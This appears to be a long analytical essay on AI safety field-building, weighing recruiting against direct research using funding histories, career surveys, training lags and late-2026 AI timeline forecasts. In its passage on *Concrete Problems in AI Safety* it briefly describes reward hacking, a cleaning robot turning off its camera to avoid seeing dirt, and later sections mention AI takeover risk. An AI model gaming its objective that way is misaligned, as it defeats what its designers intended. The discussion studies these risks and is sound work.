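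Suppose the value of a dollar falls by a constant percentage with each step down the ranking, and the best tenth of the money does ten times as much good as the worst tenth. The bottom 45% of the money then produces only 18% of the total benefit, and the last dollar does about a fifth as much good as the average one.

This assumes that funders could tell good grants from bad ones when making them. If they couldn't, the last grant was as likely as any other to become the next MATS, and cutting the budget by 45% would have lost about 45% of the benefit. Zabel's estimate suggests that she thought they could to some extent. But it also counts against the surge's method, because a funder that can tell which grants are best has good reason to keep checking them.

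### Has anyone looked back?

No systematic review of the surge seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Bergal's post is the closest to one. Her best guess is that work by groups focused on catastrophic risks has been very positive overall, even after allowing for what Bankman-Fried did. She mentions arguments that it wasn't, or that large parts of it were unusually harmful, but mostly doesn't address them. She joined Zabel's team in 2021, so she is partly judging her own grants.

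Zabel wrote in 2022 that she would become much more pessimistic about her team's work if the community's growth did not pick up within a year or two. AI safety did grow quickly, but ChatGPT would have attracted people anyway. According to a later account of the field's growth, the surge helped because AI safety already had courses, fellowships and experienced people ready to put newcomers to work when AI suddenly became famous. If that is right, some of the benefit came from good timing, and the same spending in 2015 would have achieved less. In reply to that account, someone argued that a field of fewer than 1,000 people was hardly a success.

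A better review might still be possible if the Future Fund's records survive. A commenter on the fund's update suggested comparing applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed. The fund's open call drew over 1,700 applications, which its first reviewers scored out of ten. Beckstead and colleagues report that a fifth received at least six and that the fund paid for 18% of those. That is roughly 60 funded projects and 280 similar ones without a grant. Someone could look up what all these applicants are doing now and check whether the reviewers' scores predicted it. The results would need careful interpretation, because many of the winners lost their funder within months.

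## Can good research recruit better than recruiters do?

People also enter a field because they read something that makes them want to work on it. In his post on the meta trap, Wildeford suggested that good direct work may attract people better than marketing does. If so, researchers may help build the field even if they never try to recruit anyone.

### Dafoe's model

Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gave a detailed version of this view in *AI Governance* (2020). He starts from the premise that a chief executive, a general or an AI researcher will at some point make an important decision, and argues that research is useful if it helps them choose well.

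On what Dafoe calls the product model, research helps by producing written answers to specific questions. This model suits vaccine research in a pandemic, where everyone knows what the product should be. Dafoe thinks it suits AI governance badly, because the situations leaders will face are so hard to predict. He expects that any plan for international control of AI will fail if it is written many years ahead, but that people who had tried to write one would be much better prepared to advise a government when the time came.

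Dafoe estimates that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than the written product. Research draws in people with other expertise, makes researchers more competent, and gives authority to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks. It also trains and tests junior staff and widens the network that can take them on. He calls this the "field building model of research". He thinks the written product matters more in AI safety, but still accounts for less than half of the value.

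Dafoe thinks it may still be best for researchers to aim for good research rather than stop and recruit. He compares this with government funding of basic science. Agencies award grants mainly on scientific merit, although the case for public funding rests largely on by-products such as trained people and new companies.

The 80% is a guess, and only part of it concerns recruiting, since competence and authority also benefit people already in the field. The model is also a weaker argument for research over recruiting than it seems. Suppose each researcher-year has by-products worth as much as its written results. The researcher in the earlier example then gives up twice as much when she takes a year off to run her course, but her recruits' six researcher-years are also worth twice as much, so the return is still six to one. By-products are a reason to stay in research only for someone whose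 work attracts or trains far more people than her recruits' work would.

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* went further than Dafoe and claimed that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research. The commenter thought most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI and what might reduce the risk. Someone replied that newcomers who can't contribute to research still get fewer opportunities, because mentors and collaborators gain little from working with them.

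### How research brings people in

A newcomer needs a problem to work on, and a paper can supply one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out unsolved questions about how neural networks work internally. Researchers from more than a dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Harvard, wrote the paper, so a student who picks one of its problems can expect established researchers to care about the answer.

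Seeing that someone has made progress also helps. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic explained part of how a language model continues a repeating pattern. Given "ABABA", some components locate an earlier A, others pick out the letter that followed it, and the model predicts B. Saphra and Wiegreffe report in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that discoveries like this excited people who already studied the internals of language models.

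Research can make a topic respectable too. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled watching that summer's White House meetings on AI and hearing researchers insist that they should only discuss short-term issues. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which appeared at about the same time, was a paper a student could show to a sceptical supervisor. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and their four co-authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they thanked well-known figures such as Peter Norvig, Ilya Sutskever and Jeff Dean for comments or discussions.

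Finally, successful researchers become mentors and create jobs. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he took a job at Anthropic, had a "fantastic mentor" in Olah and found that mechanistic interpretability suited him very well. After that, he was almost certain to stay in AI safety. Olah's work helped keep him in the field, but field-builders had done much to bring him into it. He had earlier attended a summer camp for teenagers, joined Cambridge's effective altruism group, had a call with 80,000 Hours and done three safety internships, and he had come close to accepting a job in finance.

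### Did *Concrete Problems* make the field grow?

Amodei said on Conn's podcast that work on how machine-learning systems fail was scattered across unrelated parts of the literature, and much of it was old. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, meanwhile, were writing from outside machine learning about AI far smarter than humans. Amodei wanted the paper to fall between the two, reviewing the existing work and setting an agenda for systems that people were building or soon would be.

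The paper describes five problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points for every bit of dirt it sees might turn off its camera. A machine-learning student could start on this problem without an opinion about superintelligence.

Publication counts give little evidence that the 2016 paper started the field's growth. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that safety publications have grown increasingly fast since 2016, but attributes this partly to the spread of deep learning. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, date the increase from 2015, the year before the 2016 paper came out. In the counts from *Whose Safety?*, the big jump, from 160 safety papers to 580, came only between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had brought AI wide public attention.

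*Concrete Problems* could still have been very influential. It may have changed what people in the field worked on more than it changed how many people joined, and researchers still use its names for several of the problems. It may also have recruited a few people who later hired many others. A count of papers would not measure either effect.

### The growth of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is a better test because it has a name and a fairly clear beginning. Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021. Some of those researchers then moved to Anthropic and continued the work on language models.

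The table gives two counts of later papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched for the term in Scopus, a database of academic publications. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from papers at five leading AI conferences.

| Year | Scopus | Five conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | no figure |
| 2023 | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 23 | 27 |
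| 2025 | no figure | 100 |

The conference count rose nearly eightfold in two years, while the total number of papers at those conferences rose by 63% and the number about language models rose about fourfold. The topic grew faster than both, as one would expect if the early work had attracted people. Khanbayov and Kurban favour another explanation, that people feel more pressure to understand AI models as the models become larger and more consequential.

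Some of the growth may also come from relabelling. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that language-processing researchers were publishing similar analyses by 2016 and had a popular workshop by 2018. AI safety researchers later formed a separate community around the new term, and their money and influence gave the older group reasons to adopt it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly describes scattered research communities converging under one name. If relabelling accounts for half of the 100 papers in 2025 and none of the 13 in 2023, the rest grew no faster than papers about language models.

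The totals also depend heavily on what one counts. *Mechanist* (2026) drew on about 13,000 studies that its compilers considered relevant to mechanistic interpretability, many times more than either search for the term would find.

Recruiters also contributed to the growth, through Redwood's REMIX bootcamp and the many MATS projects on the subject. The early papers gave these programmes something to teach, and the programmes brought in more people to develop the papers' ideas. Asking the researchers who wrote those 100 papers how they came to the subject would give a rough idea of how much the papers and the programmes each contributed, but nobody seems to have done so.

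Growth around a few admired papers also has a drawback. Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that researchers in mechanistic interpretability often reinvent older methods and repeat old debates. Popular guides for newcomers often begin their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022, so their readers may not know that the earlier work exists.

### Writing and programmes in the 2023 survey

Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of career influences allows a rough comparison between writing and programmes. Yudkowsky's writing came fourth with 37 mentions (11%), one behind the Effective Altruism Global conferences. William MacAskill's had 17 (5%), Peter Singer's 14 (4%), Bostrom's and Toby Ord's 12 each (4%), and the blogger Scott Alexander's nine (3%). The six authors together had 101 mentions, compared with 82 for university groups, although some respondents probably named more than one author.

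Yudkowsky alone got more than half as many mentions as 80,000 Hours did with its whole staff. But the survey shows only the writers who succeeded, so a researcher thinking of writing a book can't assume she will be one of them.

Most of this writing isn't research, so the survey is better evidence that persuasive writing recruits people than that technical papers do. Yudkowsky's writing includes a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, which both Nanda and Ryan Kidd of MATS read as teenagers. Singer and MacAskill are known mainly for arguments about how to do good. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is closer to research, but it is a book for general readers. Seven of Redwood's nine mentions were for its bootcamps.

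The comparison is also rough for other reasons. Some of the books and blogs had been available for many years and had far more readers than any programme had participants. Writing and programmes also tend to affect people at different stages. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy of Ord's *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard, then joined a weekly discussion group, a workshop and a bootcamp. Kidd credits a MATS reading group with introducing him to the ideas of three alignment researchers. It isn't clear how either of them should divide the credit between the writing and the people who introduced him to it.

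### Redwood and MATS

Shlegeris chose research when he built Redwood, but he says a rule against working on MATS early on "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity". He told Bergal that MATS looked "at the very least competitive" with Redwood's approach and had been involved in a huge amount of research he was glad to have.

This is good evidence against a rule that people should always choose research, but weaker evidence that MATS did more than Redwood. Mentors would have written some of the MATS papers without fellows, but papers are only part of what MATS has produced, since most of its alumni now work in the field. Nobody seems to have compared the two organisations' results per year of staff time.

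It would be hard for good research to recruit better than recruiters do, because research and recruiting depend on each other. Redwood found Adam Kaufman through MATS, which could not have trained him without researchers willing to mentor. Evan Hubinger, also a MATS mentor, encouraged Marius Hobbhahn to start Apollo Research. Lee Sharkey later led the paper on open problems there, and it now gives newcomers problems to work on. Shlegeris encourages Redwood's staff to do some field-building and plans to do a fair amount himself, so he evidently doesn't think good research makes recruiting unnecessary.

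Research also attracts only people who come across it. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, Oliver Habryka argued that most safety researchers rely on places like LessWrong, which he runs, for their work to have any effect. He said he can see within weeks whether a change to the site affects what people read, while a researcher may publish a report only every six months to two years. He has a point about speed, but more readers don't necessarily mean less risk from AI, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

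### Should field-builders do research first?

Some people think field-builders should have done research themselves. One researcher argued in 2026 that someone who has never had a research project fail makes decisions whose downsides fall on other people. Such a person won't know how it feels to spend a year on an idea they can't explain to anyone, so they will struggle to help a newcomer through it. He suggested that field-builders try some unusual research for six months before returning. He compared field-building to football, where most good managers used to be players.

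He also worries that field-builders who can't judge research leave the choice of topics to a few mentors, so newcomers all end up working on similar things. He cites a theorem by the social scientist Scott Page about groups that average their numerical guesses:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

If the right answer is 10 and two people guess 6 and 14, their average is exactly right. If both guess 14, each is still off by 4, but now their average is too. The theorem doesn't apply directly to research, because a field doesn't average its projects. A simpler argument for variety is that it raises the chance that someone is working on an approach that succeeds.

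Habryka makes a related argument about incubators, which help people start organisations. He told Chen that he had advised perhaps two dozen people against starting an incubator, usually because they had never produced anything valuable in the area themselves. His model is the start-up incubator Y Combinator, whose founders had already built companies. He is a little less worried about funders without such experience, since they have less influence on an organisation's culture. He accepts that the multipliers can be enormous, and finds it hard to imagine that Paul Graham could have done anything as influential as starting Y Combinator.

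Programmes started by students, such as MATS and 80,000 Hours, are a problem for the strict version of this view. Rachel Weinberg had decided against research before she founded The Curve, but she had already helped run other conferences, so she arguably met Habryka's standard. Kidd took part in MATS before he ran it, so he knew what fellows went through even though he had not had a career in safety research.

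How much research experience a field-builder needs probably depends on what she has to decide. Someone who chooses mentors or research topics needs to recognise good work, or to know whose judgement to trust. Someone who organises housing, events or a reading group needs much less research experience.

Whether six months of research is worthwhile also depends on how long she will stay in field-building. In the earlier example, a year of recruiting yields six researcher-years, so six months away from it loses three, or two and a half after counting the research she does herself. If she planned to recruit for five years in total, the experience would have to make her about 9% more productive in her remaining time to make up for that loss, which seems achievable. A student who will run a university group for only two years would need an improvement of about 28%, and would probably do better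 to ask a researcher for help with the curriculum.

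## How much time must be left for recruiting to pay off?

A researcher who spends next year on her own experiments will have some results by the end of it. If she spends the year recruiting, the field gets nothing back until her recruits have learned enough to do useful work. That could be too late if AI can do the research by then, or if governments and companies have already made the decisions that the research could have informed.

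### A switching rule

Suppose a year of recruiting brings in *g* extra researchers, each as good as the recruiter. They start useful work *d* years after that year begins, which is the training lag, and human research stops mattering *T* years from now. The recruits then do g(T − d) researcher-years of work, and the recruiter has given up one. Recruiting wins if

g(T − d) > 1, which is the same as T > d + 1/g

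The term 1/*g* is the time the recruits need to make up for the year she spent recruiting. At the rate Wage supposed, one recruit for every two years of effort, *g* is 0.5 and this takes two years. Recruiting then beats research if more than three years are left with a one-year lag, or more than eight with a six-year lag. The table also gives the break-even time for two higher rates. It is only an illustration, since *g* is a guess in every row.

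| Extra researchers per year of recruiting | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Wage's supposition) | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 1.2 (the invented course for 50 students) | 1.8 years | 3.8 years | 6.8 years |
| 6 (BlueDot's estimate for its 2022 course, with a guess at staff time) | 1.2 years | 3.2 years | 6.2 years |

In the bottom row, training takes up nearly all of the time needed to break even. Doubling the number of recruits would shorten that time by only a month, while cutting a year from the training would shorten it by a year.

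The rule assumes that recruits stay until research stops mattering. If they leave after five years, half a recruit yields at most 2.5 researcher-years, however much time is left. The rule also treats every year of research before the cut-off as equally valuable, unlike the research discount rate, which gradually reduces the value of later work.

The calculation also leaves out recruits who recruit others. If each recruit started a group that grew by 20% a year, the group would do 3.6 researcher-years of work in three years, compared with 3 for the recruit alone, and 26 in ten years, compared with 10. This omission hardly matters if time is short but could matter a lot if it is long, although some of the later recruits would have joined the field anyway. The biggest omission is uncertainty about *T*, since nobody knows its value.

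### How long is the training lag?

In *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, Leong (2022) argued that movement-building is much less valuable when AI timelines are short. In his example, a new local AI safety group takes two years to develop good programmes and two more to expand them, then runs for five. Its members need five years to become capable researchers, then do five years of useful research. The whole process takes 19 years, so a group started in 2022 would not have its full effect until 2041. He concluded that people suited to movement-building should start sooner rather than later.

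The 19 years end when the last members finish their research, but the switching rule depends on when useful work starts. In Leong's example, someone who joined in the first month could be a capable researcher by year five, and someone who joined in the last month would be one by year 14.

One reader replied that if timelines were short, the best time for movement-building had already passed. If AI with general human-level abilities was five years away, he expected that recruiting undergraduates would not matter at all. Another doubted that training takes five years. It seemed to him that many of the best safety researchers had done useful work almost immediately, or after a year or so.

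Bergal has the same impression, but the career histories she collected vary widely. Max Nadeau, who already knew some machine learning, was helping to teach a bootcamp within weeks of his retreat. Marius Hobbhahn, who received a book on AI risk in his first week at university, began safety research seven years later. The lag depends heavily on what a programme's recruits already know.

These impressions probably make the typical lag look too short. Of the people who first heard about AI safety in 2024, only the fastest have done anything notable yet, so those who need five years aren't counted. A programme could correct for this by following everyone in one cohort and recording what share had done useful work after one, two and five years. Without such figures, it seems reasonable to assume a lag of one year for people who already have most of the skills and several years for a typical undergraduate.

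Setting up a programme can be much faster than Leong assumed. In early December 2026, *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) described designing a two-week programme for people who want to found AI safety organisations, and recruiting 30 participants for it, in five days. It is too early to know whether the participants will found anything useful. Someone who joins an existing programme avoids most of the set-up time.

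### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its members have changed their forecasts several times in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

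The forecasts moved again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every forecaster in the group expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

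The main reason for the change was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that capabilities at the company had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and thinks AI itself is probably the main reason they are still improving at that pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that, to double the pace of progress, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff report. The speedup must be much more than twofold because better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and they run out of easy ideas sooner when they work faster. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence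 within a year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted material.

Anthropic's staff expect much faster AI progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the company's staff, but only 39% of US adults, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, compared with 5% of US workers, think that by then AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work.

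The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports far later dates, which a panel of outside specialists gave in April and May. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, gave 2047.

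Some of this gap exists because the forecasts are for different milestones. AI could make a great discovery, or replace most AI researchers, years before it outperforms good professionals in every office job. For someone training technical researchers, the date when AI replaces researchers matters more, so 2050 is probably too late a value for *T* even if the panel is right. But the different milestones can't explain the whole gap, because the AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work is for a milestone close to the panel's and is still about two decades earlier. The panel also answered before METR published its findings.

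Recent track records favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months would have done well as predictions for the next six to 18 months. This is a good reason to trust the panel less about the next few years, but it is weaker evidence about the 2040s, because nobody can score those forecasts yet.

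A recruiter can weigh the competing forecasts by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks research will stop mattering either at the end of 2027 or in 2050, and that a year of recruiting brings in half a researcher, who stays for five years. Her recruiting yields nothing if the early date is right and 2.5 researcher-years if the late one is. A year of doing research herself yields one researcher-year, so recruiting is the better bet if she gives the late date more than a 40% chance. At the invented course's rate of 1.2 extra researchers a year, a 17% chance would be enough.

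### Why a single date gives the wrong answer

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should plan with a wide spread of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He also uses Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that it arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in later terms.

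The table applies the switching rule to that forecast. It puts the arrival date near the middle of each term and assumes 15 years for the later ones.

| When AI matches top experts | Chance | Years left | Years of work per recruit, lag of 1 year | Years of work per recruit, lag of 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Next term | 35% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| The term after | 13% | 8 | 7 | 2 |
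| Later | 24% | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Weighted average | | | 5.3 | 2.4 |

Averaged over the whole spread of arrival dates, each recruit with a six-year lag does 2.4 years of work. At Wage's rate, that is worth 1.2 researcher-years for each year of recruiting, slightly more than the researcher gives up. Planning only for the median date, which falls in the next term, about four years away, would make these recruits seem useless, because they would finish training two years too late. Planning only for the average date, a little over six years away, would be almost as misleading.

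The median forecast for AI's arrival is a misleading guide to the value of recruiting, because the losses are limited and the gains are not. The loss is the same whether AI arrives one year before a recruit is ready or five, but each extra year after the recruit is ready adds another year of work.

With the longer lag, nearly nine-tenths of the benefit comes from the 24% chance that AI arrives after the current term and the next two. Recruiting with this lag therefore depends on long timelines, and also on recruits staying in the field. If they leave after five years, the return falls to about 0.7 researcher-years, less than direct research would produce. With a one-year lag and the same five-year limit, recruiting still returns about 1.5.

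Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier. The result for slow training depends on how much probability he still gives to the mid-2030s and later. Moving probability from the next term to the current one would not change the result, because slow recruits contribute nothing in either.

Ord makes a similar calculation for books, which he thinks take about five years to have a real effect. He sees a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He lists training promising students among projects that pay off slowly, and thinks people working on AI risk probably neglect such projects. He accepts that direct work may be worth more now than later, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

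### Planning for short or long timelines

An early 2025 strategy for university AI safety groups drew a stronger conclusion from short timelines. Its author expected human safety researchers to be largely obsolete once AI could do 99% of remote jobs, and wrote that field-building was therefore "on a deadline". The strategy advised groups to concentrate on people who could contribute within two or three years, but also to prepare successors and keep the groups alive, because timelines might turn out longer.

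That second piece of advice looks wise in hindsight. The strategy quoted an older forecast by Kokotajlo that gave a 38% chance of AI reaching this level in 2025 or 2026. Those years are almost over and it hasn't happened. Someone who joined a group when the strategy appeared and needed a year of training could have done nearly a year of useful work by now.

Several arguments support giving short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify. If timelines are short, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's work matters more. It is also easier to guess which companies and methods will matter in 2027 than in 2040. Finally, people who prepare for an early date can change their plans if it passes, but people who prepare for a late date can't recover the lost time if they are wrong. Under one version of this argument, people should do short-timeline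 work now and long-timeline work later if the early dates pass.

The last argument works poorly for recruiting. If a student needs five years to become a good researcher, waiting until 2029 to recruit her delays her research until 2034. A field that postponed all recruiting until it was sure timelines were long would then have very few new researchers for several years.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also disputes the general case for focusing on early dates. It compares how much good a given effort would do if AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later dates leave more time to train researchers, learn from earlier work and build organisations. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. But governments and other funders would have longer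 to respond, so each person's contribution might matter less.

Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, which most discussions omit. Its two forecasters estimate that this future would be about 30 to 50% more valuable with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date, largely because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as reducing it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. Forethought thinks experienced people who can start direct work immediately may well achieve that larger reduction, but that funders probably do more good by planning for dates nearer 2035. Outreach to students looks much less valuable with the 2027 date than with either of the later ones.

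This is a rough research note, and its forecasters say they might have favoured the short timeline if they had made the same estimates on another day. But regardless of those estimates, someone who is already trained can contribute in every scenario, while a new student can contribute only if the timeline is long enough.

Another defence of recruiting young people is that governments or companies might slow AI down. The field would then have time to train people and a lot for them to do. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out this possibility, so a recruiter who uses its dates for *T* may have more time than she assumes.

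A slowdown would probably also need staff. Some lawmakers and researchers want independent organisations to audit AI companies, and one proposal in Massachusetts would give auditors access to models before release. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills and that training them may take longer than many realise.

Recruiting would be useful in a slowdown, but that is no reason to plan as if one were certain. If research will stop mattering at the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a year of recruiting yields on average only half a recruit who stays five years, the chance of a long slowdown again has to exceed 40% for recruiting to pay off.

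Recruiting is also a slow way to bring about a slowdown. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes. He argues that in many scenarios, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or much slower development within six to 12 months. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that won't produce results in time, and should lobby companies or governments instead. If he is right, people who already have the skills and contacts must do most of that lobbying, and new recruits would matter mainly after it had succeeded.

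### Dating the decisions instead of the technology

These forecasts all predict when AI will be able to do something. A grantmaking blog proposes asking instead when the most important decisions about AI will be made. Some may already have been made, and others will come years after AI can automate research, when people decide how to use it. Each period is then weighted by how much difference one person could make in it.

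Its main example is a student who starts a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027. The degree makes her 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036, after which it makes no difference. If she expects powerful AI at the end of 2033 and counts only the years before it, the degree breaks even, because five years of work after graduation at 1.4 times her normal effect equal the seven ordinary years she could have worked without it.

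Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by March 2031. But of the total importance of all decisions, he would assign only 15% to those made before 2029, 25% to 2029 to 2032, 20% to 2033 to 2036, and 40% to later years. On those figures, the degree comes out slightly ahead, 63 to 60.

The proposal then treats influence before 2029 as three times as valuable as influence from 2029 to 2036, and influence after 2036 as a third as valuable. With these weights, the four shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and the degree loses by 87 to 60. The proposal's author warns that the weights could be totally wrong.

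The same figures can replace the single cut-off in the switching rule. If importance is spread evenly within each period, a year of research in 2027 covers 22% of the total. A recruit who starts useful work in 2028, after a one-year lag, and stays covers the other 78%, so half a recruit covers 39% and recruiting does more good. Half a recruit covers 22% if the lag is four years, the same as research, and 16% if it is six years, when research does more good. If recruits stay only five years, recruiting is barely ahead even with a one-year lag, at 23% to 22%.

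Without the extra weight on early years, recruiting contributes much more. The researcher's year covers only 7.5% of the total, while half a recruit with a six-year lag covers 30%. So for slow training, an error of a few years in Greenblatt's dates affects the answer less than how much more one person can achieve now than later, which nobody has measured.

Estimating the time left for recruiting by when the most important decisions will be made probably suits policy work better than technical research. A policy adviser can be useful as long as people still have choices to make, but AI might replace a technical researcher before the most important ones are made. Estimates of when those decisions will happen are also harder to check than forecasts of what AI can do, because people may disagree, even years later, about which decisions mattered most.

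## Should recruiters turn from students to mid-career experts?

A recruit who has already run experiments, managed a team or worked in government has less to learn than an undergraduate. This is a strong reason to recruit people in mid-career if AI may soon do much of the research. But many of the field's programmes developed around students, who are easier to find and persuade.

### What experience is worth

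Under the switching rule, with Kokotajlo's spread of dates, a recruit with a one-year training lag does 5.3 years of work on average, and one with a six-year lag does 2.4. If experts have the one-year lag and students the six-year lag, a recruiter has to bring in 2.2 students to match one equally productive expert, or 4.4 if the expert is twice as productive.

The advantage shrinks if experts are slow to start. With a three-year lag, an expert does 3.9 years of work on average, and 1.6 students would do as much. Some students also need far less than six years, especially if they can already program.

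Experienced people may also ease the shortage of supervisors. A new student takes up a mentor's time, but someone who has led a research team can soon mentor others. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that fast-growing organisations mainly want people who can quickly become managers. He believed one manager on Anthropic's alignment team had 18 people reporting to them.

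Officials and executives may also take an experienced person more seriously. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, based on conversations with senior staff at AI safety organisations, reports that the field lacks people who know how businesses and governments work and can talk to them credibly. One participant said that their colleagues in AI safety were, on average, much younger than those in any other sector they had worked in.

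### What students offer

A small staff can reach many students. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, notes that Kairos supported AI safety groups at many universities with only three employees until that spring. The review found nothing on a similar scale for experienced people.

Students also give up less by changing course. An undergraduate who tries a summer fellowship and dislikes it can still become a software engineer. A 45-year-old with children may have to leave a secure, well-paid job for a three-month programme with no guarantee of work afterwards.

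A student also has more working years left, but this matters only if human research stays useful for a long time. Suppose a 20-year-old needs five years of training, a 45-year-old needs one, and both retire at 65. The student's total years of research would overtake the expert's only after 24 years. On most forecasts that recruiters now use, AI will have replaced human researchers well before then.

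The best evidence for recruiting students is its track record. University groups were the most common answer in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of career influences, and Max Nadeau, Adam Kaufman and Marius Hobbhahn all became interested in AI risk before or during university. This shows that recruiting students can work very well, but not that recruiting experts would have worked worse, because few programmes had tried it.

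The two groups may also differ in how well they use AI tools, though people disagree about which uses them better. Kidd thinks young people have a good chance of being unusually skilled with them. Some employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 said senior engineers used AI coding tools far better, because juniors often accepted badly designed code.

The right choice depends partly on the recruiter. Carey found that his friends were the easiest people to recruit. A student organiser's friends are mostly students, so she would probably do badly if she gave up her reading group to approach civil servants. An engineer who joined the field at 40 has former colleagues who might listen to her, and she would find most undergraduates harder to reach.

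### Which experts add the most?

Machine learning researchers have the least to learn because they already know how to run experiments. For this reason, accounting for delay in the Center for AI Safety's models reduced the estimated value of programmes for professionals much less than that of programmes for students. A researcher who leaves capabilities work also slows it slightly, unless her employer can easily replace her.

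*Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, the early 2025 strategy for student groups, put graduate students and professors first for this reason. It suggested sending them relevant papers, telling professors about funding, and going to their office hours if they didn't answer emails. It also said that students with technical skills who could not contribute to safety research within three years should consider governance instead.

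One commenter thought the strategy exaggerated the advantage of graduate students. He wrote that people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the best work, and that undergraduates would often look more promising over two years. One possible reason is that doctoral students have a thesis to finish and a supervisor to satisfy. If he is right, a few extra years of study matter much less than being able to start full-time work soon.

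The value of recruiting managers and operations staff depends on the job. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but want programme managers who already understand it. A recruiter achieves little by persuading an accountant to care about AI if an organisation could have hired one through an advertisement. Kidd says MATS hires only about 2% of applicants for operations jobs, and that many such jobs need no special knowledge of AI safety.

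A head of operations is harder to find and may add much more, since an organisation without one may be unable to grow. According to the review, employers want someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who lack that commitment.

Employers disagree about whether research managers, who help researchers plan and finish their projects, need a background close to research. One participant in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that even a strong project manager would struggle without one. Another thought that such a person could pick up the context in weeks and that seniority mattered more. MATS has hired at least one research manager from well outside the field, who had spent ten years as an actuary. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that field-builders' easiest gains would come from finding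 "amplifiers", his term for people who help research teams grow.

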